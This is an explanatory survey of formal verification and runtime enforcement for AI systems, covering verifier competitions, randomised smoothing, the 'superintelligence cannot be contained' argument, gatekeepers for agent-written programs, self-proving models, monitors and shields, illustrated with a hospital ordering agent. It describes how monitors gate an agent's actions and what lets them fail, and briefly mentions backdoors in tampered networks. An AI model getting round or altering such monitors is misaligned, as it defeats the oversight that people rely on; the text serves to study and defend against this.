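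Most questions about images concern local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph that the network labels correctly and tries to prove that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. The proof covers only that photograph and its near copies, so researchers summarise a whole classifier by the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier can prove robustness. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%, allowing each pixel to change by 2 levels out of 255. A wider version labels 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3%. It ran out of time on 14% of images for the wider network and 7% for the narrower one. For new photographs, these percentages are only statistical estimates.

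### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program with bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but eight of the 13 entrants still gave incorrect answers. These include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955, and its developer mentions a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them.

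Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proofs are harder to check, because the competition accepts a verifier's claim that a property holds unless another entrant produces a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but its score is weak evidence of that, because the benchmark's designers had removed questions for which a standard attack found a counterexample. A program that approved everything would probably have scored just as well. The designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

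Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 questions with no incorrect answers. That is impressive, but a test result doesn't show that Vibecheck is sound. The organisers hope eventually to require a certificate with each proof. Until then, anyone relying on a proof has to trust the whole verifier.

Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. An input very close to the boundary can therefore break the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the entrant still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another entrant's proof. This makes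 the scoring reproducible but doesn't settle which entrant was right. A hospital that wants a proof about the network it runs should ask whether the verifier accounts for rounding.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids case splitting altogether, because it needs only the network's answers. Suppose a classifier f reads a scanned note and names the drug. For each scan, the hospital makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on all of them and takes the most common answer. Call this whole procedure g. If f names the same drug on a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives that answer for every image within a distance of

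R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from the original scan. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution: a normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean.

The formula comes from the case where all the images f reads as "insulin" lie on one side of a flat boundary at distance d from the scan. A noisy copy of the scan stays on that side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). An attacker who moves the scan to the boundary lowers this probability to one half, below which the vote can change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case, since with any other shape and the same p, the attacker has to move the scan at least as far.

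For example, let pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with σ = 0.5. The hospital runs f on 1,000 noisy copies and gets "insulin" every time. By the 3/n rule, it can state with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.997. Since Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, the certified radius R is about 1.37. An attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, a distance of 1, without changing the answer. Turning two pixels is a distance of 1.41, which is outside the guarantee. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the guarantee covers about 12 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. For a scan of 1,000 by 600 pixels, it covers less than half a level. Using 10,000 copies that all agree raises R only to 1.72.

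This certificate is statistical, because the hospital estimated p from a sample. There is up to a 5% chance that the sample gives too high a bound on p, which would make the radius too large. The certificate also applies to g, the vote, rather than to f. A single altered pixel might still fool f when it reads the scan once without added noise, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to use the vote and run f 1,000 times per scan. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) notes that smoothing scales to large transformers but requires retraining the classifier on noisy inputs. The guarantee also covers only changes within the radius. Rotating the page slightly could move the scan far outside it, although a pharmacist would hardly notice.

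### Shorter proofs from understanding

Smoothing ignores a network's internals, and a verifier such as α,β-CROWN treats them only as arithmetic. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how the network performs its task. They trained small one-layer transformers to return the largest number in a list and proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

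Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The most direct proof runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 lists and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number on the list multiplies the work by 64. Now suppose the weights show that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof then only has to show that the largest number always gets enough attention to outweigh the others. It might do this by considering three numbers at a time (the largest, the last on the list, and one other number), which makes 64^3 = 262,144 combinations.

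The shorter proof gives a weaker result because the real weights follow the simple explanation only roughly. Unless the remaining irregularities are checked one by one, the proof has to cover the case where they all do as much damage as possible. For example, 100 irregularities that each shift a score by 0.01 could shift it by 1 if they all pointed the same way, but would typically shift it by about 0.1 if their directions were random. Gross and colleagues call these irregularities structureless errors and regard their compounding as a key obstacle to short proofs.

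"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on accuracy, using 151 small networks trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. However, the paper found no way to shorten the proof much for the part of the network that copies the number to the output. The task is also a toy one, and the networks lacked some standard parts of a language model.

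Researchers have since used the method mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a version in which a program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy will be low or the program will need a lot of computing time. This check is useful because a plausible explanation can easily be wrong. By 2026, Hadad and colleagues had also developed a way to find, with provable guarantees, the parts of a vision network responsible for a behaviour.

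### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around structureless errors is to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had proposed a general approach of this kind in 2022. It treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason why they are not, and then corrects the estimate.

The dose network can illustrate this. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then h1 and h2 each have mean 1/6 and variance 1/18 (the variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean). If the two were independent, the variance of y would be

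1/18 + 1/18 = 1/9

Someone then points out that h1 and h2 are never both positive, so their product is always 0 instead of averaging 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The correction subtracts twice this amount and gives

1/9 − 2/36 = 1/18

which is the true variance. The first estimate was too high by a factor of two, and one observation about the network's structure was enough to fix it.

For a large network, such an estimate could take far less computation than a proof. It might also cover failures too rare to turn up in sampling. But it doesn't provide a bound, because an unnoticed dependence can make it wrong by any amount. This is a serious weakness if someone may have tampered with the network, since a backdoor depends on a combination of inputs that looks like coincidence to anyone but the attacker. Testers also can't easily check an estimate for an event that happens once in a billion uses, so a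 hospital should treat it only as a reason to investigate or to be slightly less concerned.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to rigorously bound the probability of an unsafe output, not just estimate it. According to the paper, adapting importance sampling and similar techniques to language models is an open challenge.

### How large a language model can be

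Each proof of inference for Llama 4 Maverick covers a single calculation. Proofs that cover a whole set of inputs exist only for parts of much smaller models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that researchers attach to a language model to translate its internal activity into readable features, such as "this passage is about growing a pathogen". They examined how far such a network can deviate from the model it is meant to describe. They worked mainly with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and also verified components of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

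For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms, recorded the values that reached a given layer, and defined a region containing them. A verifier then proved an upper bound on the difference between the stand-in and the real model for every point in that region. The bounds were large, especially in later layers. Attacks found actual differences that also grew from layer to layer, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't explain the pattern. Retraining one of the stand-ins with the bound as part of the training objective reduced the bound by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would survive synonym substitutions. Part of the problem is GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

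These proofs cover one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every possible output of one block of layers falls within the region they verified for the next. The regions they can currently handle are too small for this, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2. Larger regions make the bounds looser, so later layers need still larger regions.

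A verifier needs memory for the network's weights and for many further numbers that describe its bounds. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two GPUs and used interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds, then measured how much looser the final bounds became. With two layers, the final bounds matched CROWN's almost exactly, but they were off by about 2.5 to 6 with four layers and by about 750 to 800 with six. The bounds were still correct, but far too wide to prove anything useful. Another way of dividing the work kept the bounds identical but cut peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

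Progress is still likely. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, although current methods handle only small networks. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that scaling to large models was a persistent problem and that tests in real use were scarce.

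### What the proof should establish

The other obstacle is the lack of a specification for requirements such as "never misleads a doctor", which faster verifiers would not provide. Even a computer that could run the hospital's model on every possible 100-token message (about 10^470 messages with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens) could not count the misleading answers until somebody defined "misleading" precisely enough for a program to apply. The same difficulty arises for a model with 1,000 parameters. Even with a precise specification, such as "return the largest number", it might be impossible to prove that a large enough network meets it.

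Even the set of inputs that a proof should cover is hard to specify for language. For a photograph, "every pixel changes by at most 2 levels" defines the set exactly, and most people would agree that the label should stay the same. There is no similarly natural definition of a small change to a sentence. Changing "give" to "do not give" adds two words and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the original. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody has developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning. It adds that most defences used with language models, including the standard training on human feedback, do not yet have provable guarantees.

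Researchers took a different approach with the sentence classifiers at VNN-COMP. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of requests for medical advice and of questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model converted each version into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence. The verifier had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box the same way. It succeeded for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and someone may phrase the same question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between a problem and the numbers that represent it the embedding gap.

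Honesty is also difficult to prove on the output side, because a definition based on what the model "believes" requires a reliable way to read those beliefs from its internal activity. The results on GPT-2 suggest that the tools for this are not yet faithful enough to support a proof.

These methods can be more useful to the hospital on a smaller network. Suppose the hospital forecasts demand for each drug with a network that has five inputs, such as current stock and last month's use. That network could be about the size of those in ACAS Xu. The managers could ask for a proof that the forecast never falls when last month's use rises and the other four inputs stay the same. The whole specification fits in one sentence that the pharmacist could read.

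## What impossibility theorems rule out

The hospital could get a proof about a forecasting network with five inputs. Some researchers have argued that nobody could ever get one about a very advanced AI, however much computing power they had. Their arguments build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can predict, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

### From stopping to safety

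Suppose a checker existed that takes the text of any program and an input, and always reports correctly whether the program will stop or run forever on that input. One could then write a program G that takes the text of a program p and runs the checker on p with p's own text as input. G loops forever if the checker reports "stops", and stops if it reports "runs forever".

Suppose we run G on its own text. If the checker outputs that G stops, G loops forever, and if it outputs that G runs forever, G stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The problem of deciding whether a program will stop is called the halting problem.

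Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But no method can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If one could, running that method alongside the program would always determine whether the program halts, which Turing's theorem rules out.

The step from stopping to safety is short. Suppose the hospital's agent can write programs, and the managers want to know before running one whether it will ever order above a cap. Take any computation C that can't itself send orders, and consider this program:

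run C, then order 900 boxes of a drug with a cap of 500

The program runs C before placing the order that breaks the cap, so it is safe exactly when C never stops. A checker that could decide the safety of every program could therefore also decide, for every C, whether it stops. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example only a few lines long. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, so the program would pass any test of practical length. Turing's theorem excludes a single method that would settle this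 case and all others, but it doesn't exclude a proof of the conjecture, which would also prove this program safe.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. It is easy to check whether a program contains a command that sends orders, and a program with no such command and no other way to send orders can't break the cap.

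### The argument about superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. The paper models this AI as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world. It defines the AI as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines whether R would cause harm given D.

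They also assume that R can simulate any other program, that D includes every input such a program could have, and that R's language has at least one explicit command that harms people. They then build the program above, with that command in place of the order for 900 boxes. No function Harm can be right about every program of this kind, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

The undecidability proof is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the words "lets it act otherwise" in the definition of containment. A guard that sometimes blocks a harmless action does not meet this definition, even if it never lets a harmful one through, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a guard. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, but expect them to leave a small, positive error rate. That is true when all errors are counted together, but the only error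 a sound verifier makes is to block harmless actions.

A proof that no method can predict what every program will do does not rule out predicting what a particular program will do, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what a specific program will do, and they can write it to be easier to predict.

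Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI better than people at all their routine tasks wouldn't need to run them. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but has reasons for choosing which ones to do.

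CSER may be conceding too much here, because a system can run arbitrary programs and still have provable properties. The seL4 proof, for example, covered any code the hackers ran in their compartment of the quadcopter's computer.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, so it can't help with machines that run on general-purpose languages and take the whole world as input. The proofs about Signal and 123 open-source libraries have since weakened their objection about languages. Their objection about the world is more serious, because "harm" has no exact definition that a proof could use. But that is a problem of specification and doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

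The paper proves that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the problem. The press release from the Max Planck Society, where two of the paper's authors worked, made a stronger claim in its title, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. CSER also warned against the opposite mistake, because a program that is predictable in principle may still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

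### Which rules evidence can confirm

CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs is less reassuring when an agent writes new programs every day. Nobody chose those programs in advance, and an attacker may have influenced them. Pérez-Acle studies this case, with an AI that submits programs and a gatekeeper that must judge each one. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, but every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

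The paper covers three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. For each rule, Pérez-Acle looks for programs whose compliance depends on whether some computation C runs forever. The table shows these programs adapted to the hospital.

| Rule | Complies exactly when C runs forever | Breaks the rule exactly when C runs forever |
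|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the cap | Run C, then order 900 boxes | None exists |
| Publish nothing that depends on a secret bit | Run C, then publish the secret | If the secret is 0, publish 0 at once; if it is 1, run C and then publish 0 |
| Answer every request eventually | On request n, run C for n steps; if C has stopped by then, hang, otherwise answer | Run C, then answer |

No method can confirm that C runs forever for every C that does. The middle column therefore shows that, for each of the three rules, no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies. The right-hand column shows that, for each of the last two rules, no method can confirm a violation for every program that violates it. Violations of the cap can always be confirmed, because the number of steps before the forbidden order is a certificate. Anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the order.

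The result for secrets depends on what the observer can see and has to detect. In Pérez-Acle's model, the observer sees what a program publishes but not when, and can't tell whether a silent program has stopped. If the program has published 0 for one secret and nothing yet for the other, the observer can't tell whether it is leaking or just slow. The problem would be different for an observer with a clock, or for one who only had to catch two runs publishing different values.

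The general rule behind these cases is that evidence can confirm a property of visible behaviour for every program that has it only if a finite record always establishes the property and nothing the program does later can undo it. Pérez-Acle suggests writing requirements in that form where possible. "The program logs a pharmacist's approval before its first order" has that form when checked for one given request, but it is a much weaker guarantee than "never exceeds the cap" and can't simply replace it.

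Any sound verifier for a "never" rule fails to certify some safe programs that are not much longer than the verifier itself. Pérez-Acle constructs such a program, which searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A sound verifier can't accept such a certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. Anyone who trusts that the verifier is sound can use this argument to conclude that the program is safe. They could build the argument into a second verifier, but the same construction would give a safe program that the second verifier can't certify.

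### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes all three rules checkable. The gatekeeper can run a program for its first T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its orders have no outside effect, and see whether it exceeds the cap. The rule about answers also requires a limit on the number of requests.

Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can get the answer faster for every program by reading the code instead of running it. Consider a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, with the limit T. It then does the forbidden thing if the verdict is "permitted" and stops if the verdict is "forbidden". A checker that finishes well before step T is wrong about this program, so an always-correct checker must take nearly T steps on it, up to a constant factor that depends on the checker and the machine.

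Pérez-Acle ran this construction against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time. At every limit, each of the other seven was wrong about the program built to defeat it. These seven included one that simulated the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden command.

The same reasoning applies to real computers, which have finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. After that many steps it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will never do anything it hasn't already done. A long enough simulation would therefore always determine whether the machine is safe, but for just 300 bits it could take about 2 × 10^90 steps.

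These are worst cases. To measure how often problems arise in ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

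For the rule about secrets, even longer tests kept rejecting between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the test's length. Nearly all of the rejected programs that Pérez-Acle examined, including every one at the two longest lengths studied, published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that hard cases are rare among ordinary programs but certain to appear when someone writes programs to defeat the gatekeeper. That seems right, but the error rates exclude programs whose true status the methods could not establish, and those may well include the hardest ones. Random instructions also don't represent programs written by an AI well. The 128 steps are not a recommended length for a hospital's own tests.

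### A list the gatekeeper can check

A gatekeeper can avoid the impossibility result if it doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Let P be the set of programs it may admit, and O the smaller set it has to admit for the system to be useful. It then needs a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

and a way to check membership in A. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when some such A is decidable. If it may keep some programs waiting forever, it is enough that a method can eventually confirm every member of A.

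For the hospital, A could be the set of programs with no loops and at most 50 order commands, each with a drug and a quantity written as a number. The gatekeeper can check the cap by adding up the quantities for each drug. A excludes many harmless programs, but the hospital may not need any of them. If the hospital required the gatekeeper to admit every safe program, O would equal P and no suitable A would exist.

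The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. It sometimes rejects harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. An AI agent could do this rewriting with little effort. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs for its users, instead limits how much computation each transaction may use. Proof-carrying code requires the author to supply a safety proof with the program, so the system receiving it only has to check the proof.

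Crude lists can exclude many safe machines. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine with three, four and five internal states in a simple model. A list of the machines that contain no forbidden operation covered 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the share of compliant machines covered by a list of those that never publish anything fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. More careful verifiers can do better. Pérez-Acle's sound methods issued certificates about the forbidden operation for 98.2% of the 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, with no errors.

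### The result about complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for a different kind of limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short loop can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use.

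Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies. The theorem is that, for any sound proof system whose proofs a computer can list, there is some size beyond which the system can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof adapts an argument Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the system proved that a string x has no description shorter than 1,000,000 bits. A program could go through all possible proofs until it found this one, and then print x. It would need perhaps 50,000 bits of fixed code for the search, plus about 20 bits to write down the number 1,000,000. That program would describe x in far fewer than a million bits, so the statement would be false, and a sound system can't prove false statements.

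Hasan also assumes what the paper calls richness: for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings of that length comply. Some of these compliant strings must have high complexity, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

The theorem follows from its premises, but it does not support Hasan's stronger conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. The theorem rules out a proof that a case is both compliant and complex, whereas a verifier only needs to prove that the case is compliant.

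The hospital's cap gives a counterexample. Suppose an order for 400 boxes comes with a note of a million random characters. The whole order is at least roughly as complex as the note, but a verifier can prove that it respects a cap of 500 by comparing two numbers. This works for every compliant order, whatever the note contains. Such orders also satisfy the richness assumption, because almost all of their bits are free to vary. The verifier can't prove that the note has no shorter description, but the hospital doesn't need to know that.

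Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's stronger conclusion, because if the verifier could accept such a proof for every complex, compliant case, it would be doing what the paper describes as impossible.

### Why a network is a different case

The halting problem depends on programs that can run without limit. A single pass through an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of steps, and a digital computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given size. Whether the network ever breaks an exact specification is therefore decidable, since one could in principle run it on every input. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, since there are far too many possible inputs to try and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

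Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that theorists have shown transformers can be Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. This result applies to idealised transformers with no fixed limit on their resources, whereas a real model has a limited context and finite precision. An agent that calls the model repeatedly and stores its notes on a disk can run much longer computations. Its memory is still finite, so checking it completely is again possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

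It can be far cheaper to check one answer than to check the network on every possible input.

### A proof for each answer

Amit and colleagues train models that give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. The method builds on interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that has much less computing power. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions, which can depend on earlier answers.

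For a task where every input x has one correct answer, the verifier must have two properties. An honest prover can always convince it of the correct answer, and no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with probability greater than some small number s, called the soundness error. The second property holds for every input and every prover, even a superintelligent one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power.

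The model itself has a weaker, average-case guarantee. Its verifiability, β, is the probability that, on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier that the answer is correct. So at least a fraction β − s of its answers are correct. A low β makes the model less useful but doesn't make it any easier to get a wrong answer past the verifier.

Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53. Its proof is the pair of numbers 1 and −1, because

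1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide 53, so no larger common divisor exists. If the model answered 1 instead, which also divides both numbers, it would need two whole numbers that make the sum equal 1, but every such sum is a multiple of 53. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, and s is zero.

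The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues compared several ways of training it and tested each version on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
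| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After training on answers and proofs, the model was nearly always right but failed to prove almost four in ten of its correct answers. A user would have to ask again or find the answer another way. Training the model on its own proofs that the verifier had accepted helped, but took more than a month on one GPU. The model did better when it was shown some of the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the two numbers in the proof. Models trained this way could also prove answers that needed more steps than their training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

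Developers now widely train large language models on the results of automatic verifiers, which Amit and colleagues regard as a use of the same idea. Such training can make correct answers more common, but guaranteeing that a particular answer is correct requires running the verifier on that answer.

The proof here shows that the answer is right, whichever model gave it, whereas a proof of inference, such as one from FlashProve or Sable, shows only which model gave the answer.

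In principle, the approach covers a wide range of problems. Amit and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem by Adi Shamir, which shows that every yes-or-no problem has an interactive proof if a computer can solve it using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. But their method needs a separately trained model for each task, and somebody has to define the correct answer and write the verifier.

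Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores verifiers that are trained networks. Such verifiers could extend the approach to tasks that nobody can define exactly, but the hospital would then need evidence that the verifier is sound. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who questions a model about its answer and may make mistakes.

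The hospital could start with quoted doses. The agent would attach the number of the relevant formulary entry, and a short program would look up the entry and compare its drug, patient group and dose with the agent's. The check would then reject any dose that differs from the formulary, however capable or dishonest the agent. It wouldn't show whether the agent had picked the right patient group, so the program should take the group from the patient's record instead.

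## Limits enforced while the system runs

The hospital can check each action as the agent proposes it, just as it checks each quoted dose. It puts a small program, called a monitor, between the agent and everything the agent can affect. The monitor allows an action only if it determines that the action would stay within the safe envelope. It checks only the action, so nobody has to understand the model that proposed it. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because a monitor that may refuse harmless actions doesn't have to predict everything a program will do.

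### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by following a system step by step and halting it before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about what the system has done and is about to do, not about what the system will do later or would have done with different inputs.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, in Lamport's sense of the term. The monitor checks one run at a time, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. It can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the system might stop before those steps happen. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

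The payroll ban and the quantity cap both qualify. A ban on leaking records does not, because checking it requires comparing two runs. "Every approved request is eventually met" does not qualify either, because it is a liveness property.

A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce every safety property. "Every approved request leads to an order within four hours" is a safety property, but time keeps passing when the monitor halts the agent, so halting only delays the order further. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody may be denied a computer resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor that can also act in the agent's place, for instance by sending a standard order after three hours, can enforce more properties.

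If a policy can't be enforced, enforcing a stricter one may be enough. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second. This prevents the program from leaking a file through a message, but it also blocks harmless messages. A hospital agent under this rule could not send an order for medicine after reading a prescription file.

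Schneider's result also has premises that the hospital would have to check. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor, and the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. The definition of "send" must cover every way of sending, including obscure ones. For example, if a supplier can read the ward's shared calendar, adding an entry to it counts as sending the supplier a message.

### Shields

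The cap is easy to enforce because the monitor only has to block the order that would exceed it. In physical systems, the last chance to prevent an accident often comes well before the accident itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The paper's shields therefore block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable.

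A program builds the shield from a specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the surroundings that allows for everything that might happen next. The program treats the situation as a game in which the system chooses actions and the surroundings produce the worst outcome that the abstraction permits. It marks every state that breaks the specification as lost. It then marks each state in which every available action might lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until no more states qualify. The shield blocks any action that might lead to a lost state.

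One example is a hot-water tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow could add 6 litres, enough to bring a tank at 94 litres to the limit. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level is back to 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. Between these limits, a learning program is free to find the settings that use the least energy.

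Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the specification whatever the learning program does, as long as the abstraction is right. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if an environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. The abstraction is easy to test separately. A flow meter reading of 2.5 litres a second would refute it, even if the tank has never overflowed.

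If the shield silently replaces unsafe actions during training, the program may never learn to avoid them. The shield then has to stay on after training.

### Barrier functions

A shield of this kind needs a finite list of states, whereas a car's speed and position vary continuously. For such systems, engineers use control barrier functions, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey. They look for a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe envelope, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available control makes

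dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall and the system can't leave. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as the boundary gets closer. Under some smoothness conditions, any controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system inside the envelope. A filter can enforce the inequality on an untrusted controller by changing each command only as much as needed to satisfy it.

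Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

The rule "keep more than 40 m clear" is therefore provably safe at this speed, provided that the obstacle doesn't move and the brakes act instantly. For other speeds v, with d metres clear, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/10

The distance d alone would not work, because a moving car that has reached d = 0 can't stop d from shrinking, however hard it brakes. With α(h) = h, the inequality requires braking of at least 5 × (1 − h/v). At 20 m/s, the filter does not intervene until d = 60 m. If the car is still moving at 20 m/s at 50 m, the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it requires full braking.

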